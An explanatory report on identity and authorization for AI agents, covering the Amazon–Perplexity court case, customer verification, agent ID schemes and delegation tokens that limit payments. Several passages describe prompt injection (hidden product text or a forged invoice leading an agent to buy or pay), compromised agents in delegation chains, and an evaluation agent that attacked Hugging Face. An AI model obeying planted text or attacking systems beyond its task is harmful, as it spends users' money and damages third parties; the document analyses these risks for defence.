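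A US court case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tests whose permission counts. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how it shops:

1. A user who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find an item.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
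3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The user's browser carries them out and requests the next page from Amazon.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued an injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises the decision as finding that an agent's continued access may be illegal if the site forbids it, even if the user has agreed.

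On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the judges asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. They answered that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and that the user accesses Amazon with its help. The judges held that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

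Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons.

Amazon also relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the same court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The judges found Amazon's case different because the users reached the site from their own computers. They were also wary of reading the law in a way that could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent.

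The decision covers only the meaning of "access" in hacking law and the facts before the court, and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, according to a footnote. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

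Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. It argues that applications that buy things for customers should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see people's passwords or payment details.

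A user's permission and a site's permission are separate. Ana can let an agent use her account at a shop, but she can't change the shop's terms for that account. The Ninth Circuit decided that when an agent runs in the user's own browser, the shop probably can't use hacking law against the agent's maker to enforce those terms.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts McCarthy's post, raises the possibility that the shop's remaining claims are against its own customers. He sees a hard choice. If courts strictly enforce a site's terms, people may face legal trouble for breaking rules they never read, but if courts don't, a site that has clearly refused agents has little legal support for its refusal.

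The ruling may also protect some agents better than others. ChatGPT Agent and Manus, two of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested, run in the cloud, so the website receives requests from a machine that the user doesn't own. A court could find that the company running such an agent does access the site.

Websites can still block agents by technical means, as Amazon did with Muse. Blocking gives a shop control over its traffic, but it stops purchases that customers wanted as well as those they didn't. It also works best against agents that identify themselves. If a shop turns all of these away, their makers have a reason to disguise them as ordinary browsers, which would make the shop's logs less informative. Amazon also has a commercial motive for blocking agents, since it complains that they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

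### AI developers' checks on their own customers

Companies that sell access to AI models also check who their users are. These checks matter most for models that can find and exploit flaws in software. A security engineer testing her employer's network and a criminal attacking someone else's may type the same request, so an AI company that looks only at the request must either refuse both or help both.

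Some developers therefore offer these abilities to users who have proved who they are or where they work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is one such programme. The developer treats a verified identity as evidence that the user is a defender, and has the model refuse fewer of that user's requests.

How strongly verification suggests that a user is honest depends on how much more often honest users get verified than attackers do. If 90% of honest security researchers complete the check and only 5% of attackers do, verification multiplies the odds that a user is honest by 18. If attackers can also buy access from someone who has already passed, and 45% of attackers end up with a verified account, that multiplier falls to 2.

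Attackers buy access this way, at least to ordinary AI services. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September. According to Martin, the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller can open an account, run a server that accepts customers' requests, and forward those requests to the developer under its own key. The developer sees one account, which may belong to a real person with a genuine passport.

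Forwarding other people's requests does not prove abuse, because legitimate businesses do it too. The maker of Ana's assistant sends all its customers' requests to a model developer through its own account, and the developer never deals with Ana. A developer could require a separate code for each end user, but a reseller could make up the codes.

Developers still have good reason to verify customers, even without treating verified customers as trustworthy. Someone who has handed over a real name and identity document has more to lose, because the police can find them. Verification also makes bans harder to evade, because a banned user has to steal, borrow or buy a new identity rather than return within minutes using a new email address. Resellers also need a new identity each time a developer closes an account, and they have to absorb the cost or pass it on to their customers.

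The NCSC's findings don't establish how well this works, because the agency doesn't say what share of the attacks used resold access, and nobody can count the attackers who gave up. Criminals may use resellers because direct access has become difficult or risky, or just because resellers are cheaper.

Open models limit account checks more firmly, because anyone can download one and run it without an account, leaving no customer to verify or ban. Checks on customers can therefore keep attackers only from abilities that restricted models have and open models lack. Verification is most useful soon after a developer releases a much stronger model, and less useful once open models catch up.

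A ban also requires someone to connect an attack to an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how the evidence is split between the victim and the developer. The victim sees the harmful actions and where they came from, but not which company's model was behind them. The developer has detailed logs for each account, but cannot efficiently use a victim's report to find the right session among the many running at once. Human attackers are hard to trace for similar reasons.

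In one incident, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent and began reconstructing what it had done. Hugging Face still didn't know who was running the agent. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations, which turned out to be the source of the attack. Checks on customers couldn't have prevented the attack, because the agent was working for its developer, OpenAI.

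Potential victims have defences that don't depend on how an attacker obtained a model. The NCSC says that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that none of the weaknesses involved are new. Once a company replaces a leaked key, a criminal can't use the old one, whether they have a resold account, a downloaded model or no AI at all.

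## What would a separate identity for each agent prove?

Ana's bank has trouble telling her apart from her assistant because the assistant has no identity of its own. At best, the bank knows which application Ana connected, and that application uses the same client identifier for all its customers. Several groups have proposed giving agents their own credentials, just as a company gives a new employee a badge instead of lending them the manager's.

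### IDs for finding and stopping an agent

The idea came from researchers more interested in oversight than in login. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. A few months later, Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out a design in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They wanted to help an investigator who doesn't know whom to question after an AI system causes harm, or whom to ask to shut it down. The identifier would work like an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

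In their design, the company that runs an AI system issues an ID for each *instance*, roughly one user's session. The ID contains a unique identifier, such as `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, and information about the instance. They suggest starting with a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

Those last links matter when an agent splits up its work. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make them. If the phone service records each caller's ID, police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. They concede that police could also trace IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

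A service that receives an ID can use digital signatures to check who issued it and that nobody altered it on the way. It also has to check that the ID belongs to the instance that sent it. Even if the ID passes these checks, it may be inaccurate because the issuer was dishonest or careless. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system. Even with an accurate ID for Ana's assistant, the bank wouldn't know what she had asked it to do.

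The paper recommended limited experiments, in which services would still admit agents without IDs. Each later system provides only part of what the paper proposed.

### Checking the program that sends the request

Large companies already need to tell their own programs apart, and many do so with *workload identity*, which gives an identity to a running program. SPIFFE is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Based on the description by Otsuka and colleagues, the maker of Ana's assistant could use SPIRE like this:

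1. The maker's administrators register a name for the payment program, such as `spiffe://assistant.example/payments`. They also list properties that the program must have, such as the system account it runs under and a hash of its packaged software.
2. When the program starts, it asks a SPIRE helper on the same machine for a credential.
3. The helper inspects the program and compares it with the list, a step called *attestation*. Another program on that machine can't get the credential just by asking for it.
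4. If the properties match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token that contains the registered name.
5. The program uses the certificate to open an encrypted connection in which both sides prove who they are.

Such a connection often ends at a gateway, and services behind the gateway can't identify who opened it. The program can therefore also sign each request with its private key, much as DPoP does for access tokens.

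The receiver learns that the request came from a program that met the operator's criteria. The operator sets those criteria and runs the server that issues the names, so an outsider such as Ana's bank must first decide whether to trust the operator. Within one company, that trust is rarely a problem. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. Otsuka and colleagues describe this as one of the first real-world tests of the approach for agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in May 2025, instead gives agents entries in the directory where a company manages its employees' accounts.

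The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is adapting workload identity to AI agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) wrote the original draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The version that the IETF (2026) posted in July explains how to apply existing standards and doesn't define a new protocol. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, making it an official project but not yet a standard. As recently as April, the draft's security section contained only a "TODO".

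### Agents that describe themselves

Ana's assistant may also have to deal with other companies' agents, such as a supplier's billing agent. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent's operator publish an *Agent Card*, a file at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name, its skills, where to send requests and how callers must authenticate.

An agent's operator can sign its A2A card, which shows that the card came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. But operators write their own cards, and no outside party checks their claims about the model or its behaviour. A fraudster could publish a correctly signed card for a "billing agent" under a domain name that resembles the supplier's, much as phishers did with web certificates. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed A2A in April 2026 and rated it a partial solution because it leaves identity and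 authorization decisions to other protocols.

OpenID Connect for Agents would have a login server describe the agent instead. OpenID Connect is the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, and it gives a website a signed statement about who has logged in. The 2025 proposal, written by an individual engineer and not by the OpenID Foundation, adds facts about the agent, such as its provider, model and particular instance. How far a website can rely on these facts depends on how the login server got them. If the server copied the model's name from a form the provider filled in, its signature is no evidence that the name is correct.

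### Signed requests from bots

Websites usually recognise bots by their IP addresses and by a software label that anyone can fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes that web address. The website fetches the public keys, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block the agent under that address.

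A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the message. The draft warns that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized its request. The method also has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its list, but each website may keep accepting the key until the site next updates its copy of the list.

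The charter for IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group covers websites meant for people, so it excludes interfaces like the one Ana's assistant uses to pay invoices. It also excludes authenticating the agent's user and defining a vocabulary for bots' intent. The group planned to submit its main standards for approval in April 2026, but the first working-group version of this draft came out on September 1.

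Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signatures for shopping. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how Cloudflare, which helped develop the protocol, checks agents on a shop's behalf. Visa registers agents and hosts a directory of their keys. When an agent visits the shop, Cloudflare looks up its key and verifies the signature. It also checks that the request is recent, has not been sent before, and carries a valid tag for either browsing or paying. Mastercard has a similar system called Agent Pay.

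Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says shops can "Cryptographically Verify Agent Intent". For this it lists timestamps, a session identifier, and identifiers for the key and algorithm, which show only that the signature is fresh and whose key made it. A tag that can mark the request as a payment comes closer to showing intent, but the agent chooses the tag. Suppose Ana asks a registered agent to compare printer prices, and hidden text in a product description leads it to buy one. The agent would tag the request as a payment, and the shop would see a valid signature from a Visa-approved agent.

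Some shops may rely heavily on that approval. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let all registered agents past a shop's other bot defences. This would help honest customers whose agents now get blocked, but it would also admit a registered agent that someone had deceived.

Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, at first only for its own network. Visa now offers it to merchants and independent developers, according to *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*.

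The schemes differ in who vouches for an agent and in how many agents can share one identity.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the agent | What shares one identity |
|---|---|---|
| IDs from Chan and colleagues | The company running the AI system | One user's session |
| SPIFFE | The program's operator | All copies of a registered program |
| Agent Card | The agent's operator | Everything behind one card |
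| OpenID Connect for Agents | A login server | One agent instance |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the web address | Every agent that signs under that address |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Every agent that uses the registered key |

### The container and its contents

Otsuka and colleagues argue that all current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token, a certificate or a signed card, but not the model inside, its standing instructions or the intent behind its next action. An agent can therefore pass every check and then follow a planted instruction.

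This argument groups together things that are not equally hard to verify. A model and its standing instructions are data, so software can hash them and detect any change. Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document, so that altering the model invalidates the identity. Some processors can also produce signed evidence of which code is running in a protected area, so a receiver doesn't have to rely on the operator's claim.

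Such a check would help Ana's bank. With a hash in the credential, the bank would notice if the assistant's maker switched to another model, but it would still have to find out how safe the new model was.

A hash of the model and its instructions can't detect prompt injection, however. Leaving aside any randomness in the model's output, let *w* be the model's parameters, *p* its standing instructions and *x* everything else it reads, including Ana's request and her emails:

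`action = f(w, p, x)`

`credential = sign(hash(w, p))`

A forged invoice changes *x* but not *w* or *p*, so the hash still matches. The bank would see the same valid credential whether the invoice was genuine or forged. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the access token. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about agents that an attacker hijacks mid-session.

The maker could add *x* to the hash, but that wouldn't help the bank decide whether to pay, because each new email would produce a new hash and the bank would have no list of safe hashes to compare it with. The hash might later help an investigator confirm which text the assistant had read before it paid.

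The container argument is therefore right about the agent's next action. It also holds for the model and its instructions in the systems companies have deployed so far, but this is not a permanent limit.

### What the bank could do with an agent's name

A separate identity for the assistant would still be useful to Ana's bank, even though it would reveal nothing about intent. If she disputed a payment, the bank could check its records to see whether she or the assistant had sent it. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that shared credentials undermine this kind of accountability, particularly for payments and health records. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

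The bank could also block the assistant while Ana kept using her account. If the bank and the mail provider used the same ID for the assistant, both could report it to its maker, who could shut it down everywhere. Chan and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary token, which one service can revoke without affecting what the agent does elsewhere.

With separate identities, the bank could also set separate limits. It might cap the assistant's payments at €10,000 a month and leave Ana's own limit unchanged. It could also compare each new payment with the sender's past pattern, whether the sender was Ana or the assistant.

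An agent's identity also lets a bank consider the record of the agent's maker. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 payments a year from maker A's assistants and another 1,000,000 from maker B's. Of these, 10 of A's payments and 1,000 of B's are harmful. The bank uses the detector from the earlier base-rate example, which catches 95% of harmful payments and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Maker A | Maker B | Both together |
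|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Harmful payments caught | 9.5 | 950 | 960 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 9,990 | 19,990 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 22 |

A bank that can't tell the two makers apart has to treat all 21,000 or so alerts alike. If it can tell them apart, it could investigate only the alerts about maker B, about half the work, and still find 950 of the 960 harmful payments the detector catches. The identity check gives the bank better starting odds, the prior in Bayes' theorem, but doesn't make any single payment easier to judge.

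This works only if makers keep the same names. Meunier and Major accept that an operator can abandon one web address and set up another, because their method is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A bank could give unknown makers low limits until they have built a record, but that would also restrict honest newcomers.

When the bank blocks an identity, it blocks everything that shares it. If all of a maker's assistants sign under one web address, blocking that address because of another customer's assistant would also stop Ana's payments. An ID for each session would avoid this, but it would also make Ana easier to track.

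### Privacy and gatekeeping

Chan and colleagues compare the tracking risk to that of cookies. Services that repeatedly see the same ID can work out what an agent does and infer what its user likes. If the agent's operator keeps a database linking IDs to customers, a thief could steal it or a government could demand it. Meunier and Major suggest keys that represent a company or a role rather than a person, which would protect Ana's privacy but prevent services from singling out her assistant.

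An agent could instead reveal only the facts each check requires, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes. Some cryptographic proofs go further and show that an agent holds a valid credential without revealing the credential's contents. Otsuka and colleagues reply that each check still leaves a record of when it happened and who asked for it. Together, a company's records would show in detail what its agents do.

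*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to pick out particular agents and users. An ID that named the model would be especially useful to them, because some models are far easier to deceive than others, as PromptArmor's tests showed. A fraudster who knew which model Ana's assistant used would know whether she was worth targeting. If an ID were stolen, an innocent person could also be accused of something an attacker's agent did, and Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat IDs as conclusive evidence.

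The people writing the standards are divided over gatekeeping, and *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) sets out both sides. Critics fear that websites will demand authentication from every bot, which would make new bots harder to introduce and favour large companies. They also worry that websites could stop people from using accessibility tools or agents of their choice. Supporters think the large volume of AI traffic justifies giving websites more control.

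Small operators could also benefit. A bot on rented servers builds its reputation under an IP address, and loses that reputation if the bot has to change address. Other customers using the same address may also damage its reputation. A signed identity would move with the bot and keep its reputation separate from theirs. Nottingham also points out that some bots are powerful, so limits on bots don't always favour the stronger side.

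Gatekeeping is a greater concern when one company decides which agents to approve. A shop that admits only agents in Visa's directory lets Visa choose which agents its customers can use. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* prefers identifiers that agents can generate without a central provider. These solve the naming problem, but a shop still needs a reason to trust an identifier it has never seen. Otsuka and colleagues note that even these decentralised systems need somebody to run registries and lists of revoked credentials.

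If a company blocks every agent without an official credential, Otsuka and colleagues expect some employees to move their agents to channels that it doesn't monitor. They also object that such rules favour organisations that can afford identity staff, which is a poor measure of whether an agent is safe.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

A criminal has little reason to sign requests. Meunier and Major insist that a website's operator learns nothing from a missing signature, because most requests have none. Even if every honest agent signed, this would remain largely true on ordinary websites, since people don't sign their requests and an unsigned agent could pass for a person.

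*Infrastructure for AI Agents* observes that services dealing only with agents could require an ID before any interaction, but that this would be harder for services that also deal with people. Ana's bank could therefore require an agent credential at a payment interface meant only for programs. But if she let an agent use her logged-in browser on the bank's website, the bank would again see only Ana.

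Honest makers may also prefer not to identify their agents, because identified agents are the easiest for a shop such as Amazon to block. Chan and colleagues suggest offering agents with IDs benefits such as higher rate limits or permission to skip the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. This could persuade makers whose agents a shop is willing to serve, but not those whose agents it wants to exclude altogether.

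NIST considers consumer agents harder to deal with than a company's own agents, because the service doesn't control the agent's identity and may mistake the agent for its user. The FIDO Alliance, which develops the standards behind passkeys, is looking at agent authenticators that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

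NIST's project on agent identity is not much further along. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out the idea in February, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" is the US government's new term for AI, the agency has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, but has not yet produced a draft description of the project. In the meantime, it advises companies to use SPIFFE, OAuth and key-bound tokens, which can already give their agents short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

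## How do delegation tokens limit what an agent may do?

If Ana's assistant has its own identity, her bank can tell that the assistant sent a request, but not what Ana allowed it to do. A *delegation token* names the user, the agent and the limits of the authority the user gave the agent, so the bank can refuse a request that comes from the right agent but exceeds those limits.

### Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

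South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a design that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect. They want a service to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the permissions it is using. For Ana, the design would work like this:

1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, which issues an ordinary *ID token* with facts about her.
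2. She registers her assistant with the same provider, or the assistant's maker does so in the background. An *agent-ID token* identifies the assistant and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. Ana signs a *delegation token* that authorizes this assistant to act for her. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with an expiry time and any limits she sets.
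4. The assistant presents the tokens to her bank, which checks the signatures, references and limits before granting access.

The references stop a thief from pairing Ana's delegation token with another agent's identity. South and colleagues want her signature to show that she knowingly granted the listed permissions, but few people manage signing keys themselves. If the assistant's maker kept Ana's key on its servers and signed for her, the bank would have to rely on the maker's account of what she had agreed to.

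A delegation token's description of the agent can matter as much as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as a physician and gives it a record that includes a video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

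### Turning plain language into rules

Ana would probably state her limits in ordinary words, such as "pay my regular suppliers, but nothing over €2,500". South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous for a language model alone to enforce. They suggest that a model translate the instruction into structured rules. The user reviews these rules, and ordinary software enforces them. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the directories about "projectAlpha" but not in the financial folders. The model lists the matching directories, adds a rule that denies access to "financials2023", and shows the result to the user, who can correct it.

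They base this on limits to resources, such as files and accounts, rather than tasks, such as drafting a report. Software can list resources and check them reliably. Ana's bank could enforce a list of supplier accounts but not "pay only for goods that have arrived", because it has no record of her deliveries.

The translation can go wrong. A model might take "regular suppliers" to mean everyone Ana has paid twice, and she might not notice one extra name in a long list. Hidden text could also influence the model while it writes the rules, so it should write them separately from reading her mail. The rules also become outdated as her suppliers change. South and colleagues acknowledge such problems but leave testing the translation's accuracy to later work, so how often users would approve a faulty rule remains unknown.

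Asking Ana about each unusual action would reduce the need for perfect rules, but frequent prompts lead people to approve without reading. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine cases and prompts for rare or sensitive ones. For example, Ana's agent could automatically pay the accounts on her list and ask her about any new account.

### Replacing impersonation with delegation

In the paper for the OpenID Foundation nine months later, South argues that services should move from impersonation to explicit delegation. A delegation token names both Ana and her assistant, so the bank can apply separate limits to each.

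South finds that existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls the agent, the login server and the tools. They work less well when an agent crosses company boundaries, continues after the user has left, or passes tasks to other agents. Shared agents are even harder to handle. Suppose Ana and an employee both use an assistant in a team chat, and only Ana may see the payroll. If she asks about it in the chat, the assistant has permission to fetch the figures, but the employee would see the answer. South knows of no widely used protocol that supports one agent working for several people with different permissions.

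### Token exchange, step by step

The usual way to obtain a token with both names is *token exchange*, published as RFC 8693 in the numbered series that contains the internet's technical standards. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program trades one token for another that suits a different service or purpose. Suppose Ana's assistant already holds a token that represents her and another that identifies the assistant:

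1. The assistant sends both to the bank's login server, with Ana's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
2. The server validates both tokens. It should also authenticate the program making the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for more.
3. The server decides whether this assistant may act for Ana. Her token can contain a `may_act` field that names an authorized actor, and the bank can apply its own policy as well.
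4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, which can have a narrower scope than the original.
5. The assistant presents the new token to the payment server.

A readable version of the new token might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.anasbank.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "anas-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://payments.anasbank.example",
  "scope": "payments.create",
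  "exp": 1780999200
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `sub` is the person whose authority the assistant is using, and `act` is the assistant. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. The expiry time, `exp`, is 10:00 UTC on June 9, 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The server signs the token, so the assistant can't change the scope or expiry time.

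If the assistant sends only Ana's token in the first step, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token. Even if the assistant also sends its own token, the standard doesn't require the server to name both parties in the new token. A bank can therefore support token exchange without supporting delegation.

### Stating a payee and an amount

The sample token allows any payment, because its scope is still `payments.create`. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), lets a program ask for something more specific. The token could carry this in place of the scope:

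```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "payee": "Delta Paper",
  "account": "delta-account-1",
  "max_amount": "2400.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The payment server would refuse a payment of €2,500, or of any amount to another account. The field names in this example are invented, because each service has to define its own. Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that the extension supplies a structure but no common vocabulary for agents. Ana's assistant would therefore need to use a different set of fields for each bank.

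This protection depends on where the payment details come from. If the bank takes the account number from a list that Ana has confirmed, a forged invoice with a different number fails. But if the assistant requests a token to pay the forged invoice, the request will contain the fraudster's account number. The bank would then issue a token for exactly that payment unless someone checked the details first.

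The token can also contain a fingerprint of the assistant's public key in a field called `cnf`, which ties the token to the matching private key. With DPoP, described earlier, the assistant signs a proof that covers the request's web address and time but not the payment details. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) has the assistant sign the tool's name and all its arguments. Changing €240 to €2,400 on the way to the bank would then invalidate the proof.

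Payments also need protection against reuse of the same proof. Niyikiza would require the service to record the identifier of each proof that authorizes a payment and reject any proof that arrives again. But this stops only copies of a proof. If the assistant mistakes a reminder for a new invoice, it will sign a new proof, and the bank will receive two separate, valid requests.

### Authority that can only shrink

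An agent may pass part of its work to other agents, so Ana's limits have to apply to them too. *Scope attenuation* is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it along:

`S(n+1) ⊆ S(n)`

Here *S(n)* is the set of actions that the *n*th token in the chain permits, and ⊆ means that every action in the left set is also in the right set. Software can't list every possible payment, so it compares the tokens' limits one by one. The later token may not add a payee, raise the maximum amount or extend the expiry time.

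Suppose Ana's assistant passes some invoices to a bookkeeping agent, which passes one of them to a payment agent:

| Token | Permitted payees | Maximum per payment | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S(1)*, assistant | 12 approved suppliers | €2,500 | 18:00 |
| *S(2)*, bookkeeping agent | Delta Paper and Orion Print | €2,500 | 12:00 |
| *S(3)*, payment agent | Delta Paper | €2,400 | 10:00 |

At 9:30, the payment agent asks the bank to pay Delta Paper €2,400. Each token permits no more than the one before it, and the last token permits this payment, so the bank pays.

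Now suppose the bookkeeping agent reads a forged invoice and gives the payment agent a token for up to €4,000, payable to a new account. The bookkeeping agent's signature is genuine, but the bank must refuse the token because the account isn't on the earlier list and €4,000 exceeds the €2,500 maximum. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes treating a missing limit as unlimited authority, so under its rules the bank would also refuse a token with no maximum.

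The software that creates tokens can avoid such failures by keeping only what the old token and the new request have in common:

`S(n+1) = S(n) ∩ R`

In this formula, *R* is the authority the new agent requests. A request for up to €4,000 to Delta Paper would produce a token for up to €2,500. A request to pay only the new account would produce an empty set, because no payment to that account is permitted. The bank must still check the result, since an agent controlled by an attacker might skip this calculation and write a wider token.

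#### Checking the whole chain

In Asor's design, the agent presents every token in the chain, and the bank can check them without contacting the server that issued the original. The bank verifies each signature, compares each token's limits with those of the token before it, and checks that none has expired. It also checks that the sender holds the key for the last token and that the requested payment falls within that token's limits. If any check fails, the bank refuses the request. The bank may need a recent list of revoked tokens, which it can download in advance.

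Each token also contains a hash of the one before it, which prevents agents from mixing up tasks. Suppose Ana authorizes the bookkeeping agent to pay Delta Paper for one order on Monday and for another on Tuesday. Without the hash, a payment agent that received a token for Monday's order could present it as part of Tuesday's chain, and the token might still fall within Tuesday's limits. The hash prevents this because it matches only Monday's authorization.

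These checks don't ensure that the agents in the middle make good choices. Niyikiza warns that a compromised agent can narrow authority in a way that helps an attacker. For example, the bookkeeping agent could pass on permission to pay Orion Print when Ana owes money only to Delta Paper. The bank would accept that permission because the bookkeeping agent's token covers both suppliers.

### Recording a chain or enforcing its limits

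Token exchange can also record a chain, by nesting one `act` field inside another. For the same three agents, the identity fields would look like this:

```json
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bookkeeping-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "anas-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The current actor's name is outermost, and the name of the first agent to receive Ana's authority is innermost. This would help an investigator trace a payment back through all three agents. But Jones and colleagues require a service to ignore the earlier actors when it decides whether to grant access. The names don't include the limits each agent received, so the payment server can't use them to check whether the authority widened along the way. It has to trust that the login server narrowed the authority correctly at each exchange.

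The login server can also create a false record. Sweeney describes a weakness called *chain splicing*, which someone reported to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. An agent that an attacker controls sends the server a `subject_token` from one task and an `actor_token` from another. Both tokens are genuine, so the server may issue a correctly signed token for a delegation that never happened. The `may_act` field could stop an actor that Ana never approved, but it wouldn't by itself distinguish between two tasks by an actor she did approve.

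*Macaroons*, a type of token introduced in 2014, enforce limits instead of only recording names. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can reverse to find the key. The issuer starts with a secret key *K*, and each holder can add a limit:

`code(0) = HMAC(K, token identifier)`

`code(n+1) = HMAC(code(n), new limit)`

An agent can add a limit by using the current code as the key for the next one, then passing on only the new code. A later agent can't remove the limit, because it would need the earlier code. The service uses *K* to recalculate the whole sequence of codes and checks that every limit allows the request.

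This works well when the bank both issues and checks the tokens, but badly when many companies need to check them, because each would need *K*, and anyone with *K* could also create new tokens. *Biscuits*, a later type of token, avoid this problem by using public-key signatures, but the service must run a small logic program to evaluate their rules. Niyikiza and Asor also use public-key signatures but replace the logic program with fixed kinds of limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed values.

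| Method | Who narrows authority | Does each delegation need a server? | What lets a service check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The login server | Yes | The login server's signature on the latest token |
| Macaroons | The agent passing on the token | No | The issuer's secret key |
| Biscuits | The agent passing on the token | No | The issuer's public key and a logic engine |
| Niyikiza and Asor | The agent passing on the token | No | The issuer's public key and the full chain |
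| Sweeney | A delegation server | Yes | The delegation server checks the request itself |

Sweeney's design keeps a server involved at every step so that a user can cancel an entire chain at once. The server also stores Ana's real access tokens and contacts the bank for the agents. The agents never receive those tokens, so a thief who breaks into an agent can't copy them. But the delegation server would hold many customers' tokens in one place, which is what made Salesloft's Drift system so valuable to attackers.

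### Where the standards stand

Token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP are published standards that a bank could use now. The rules for narrowing authority along a chain of agents are still mostly *individual drafts*, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which the IETF does not endorse. The drafts expire after six months unless updated.

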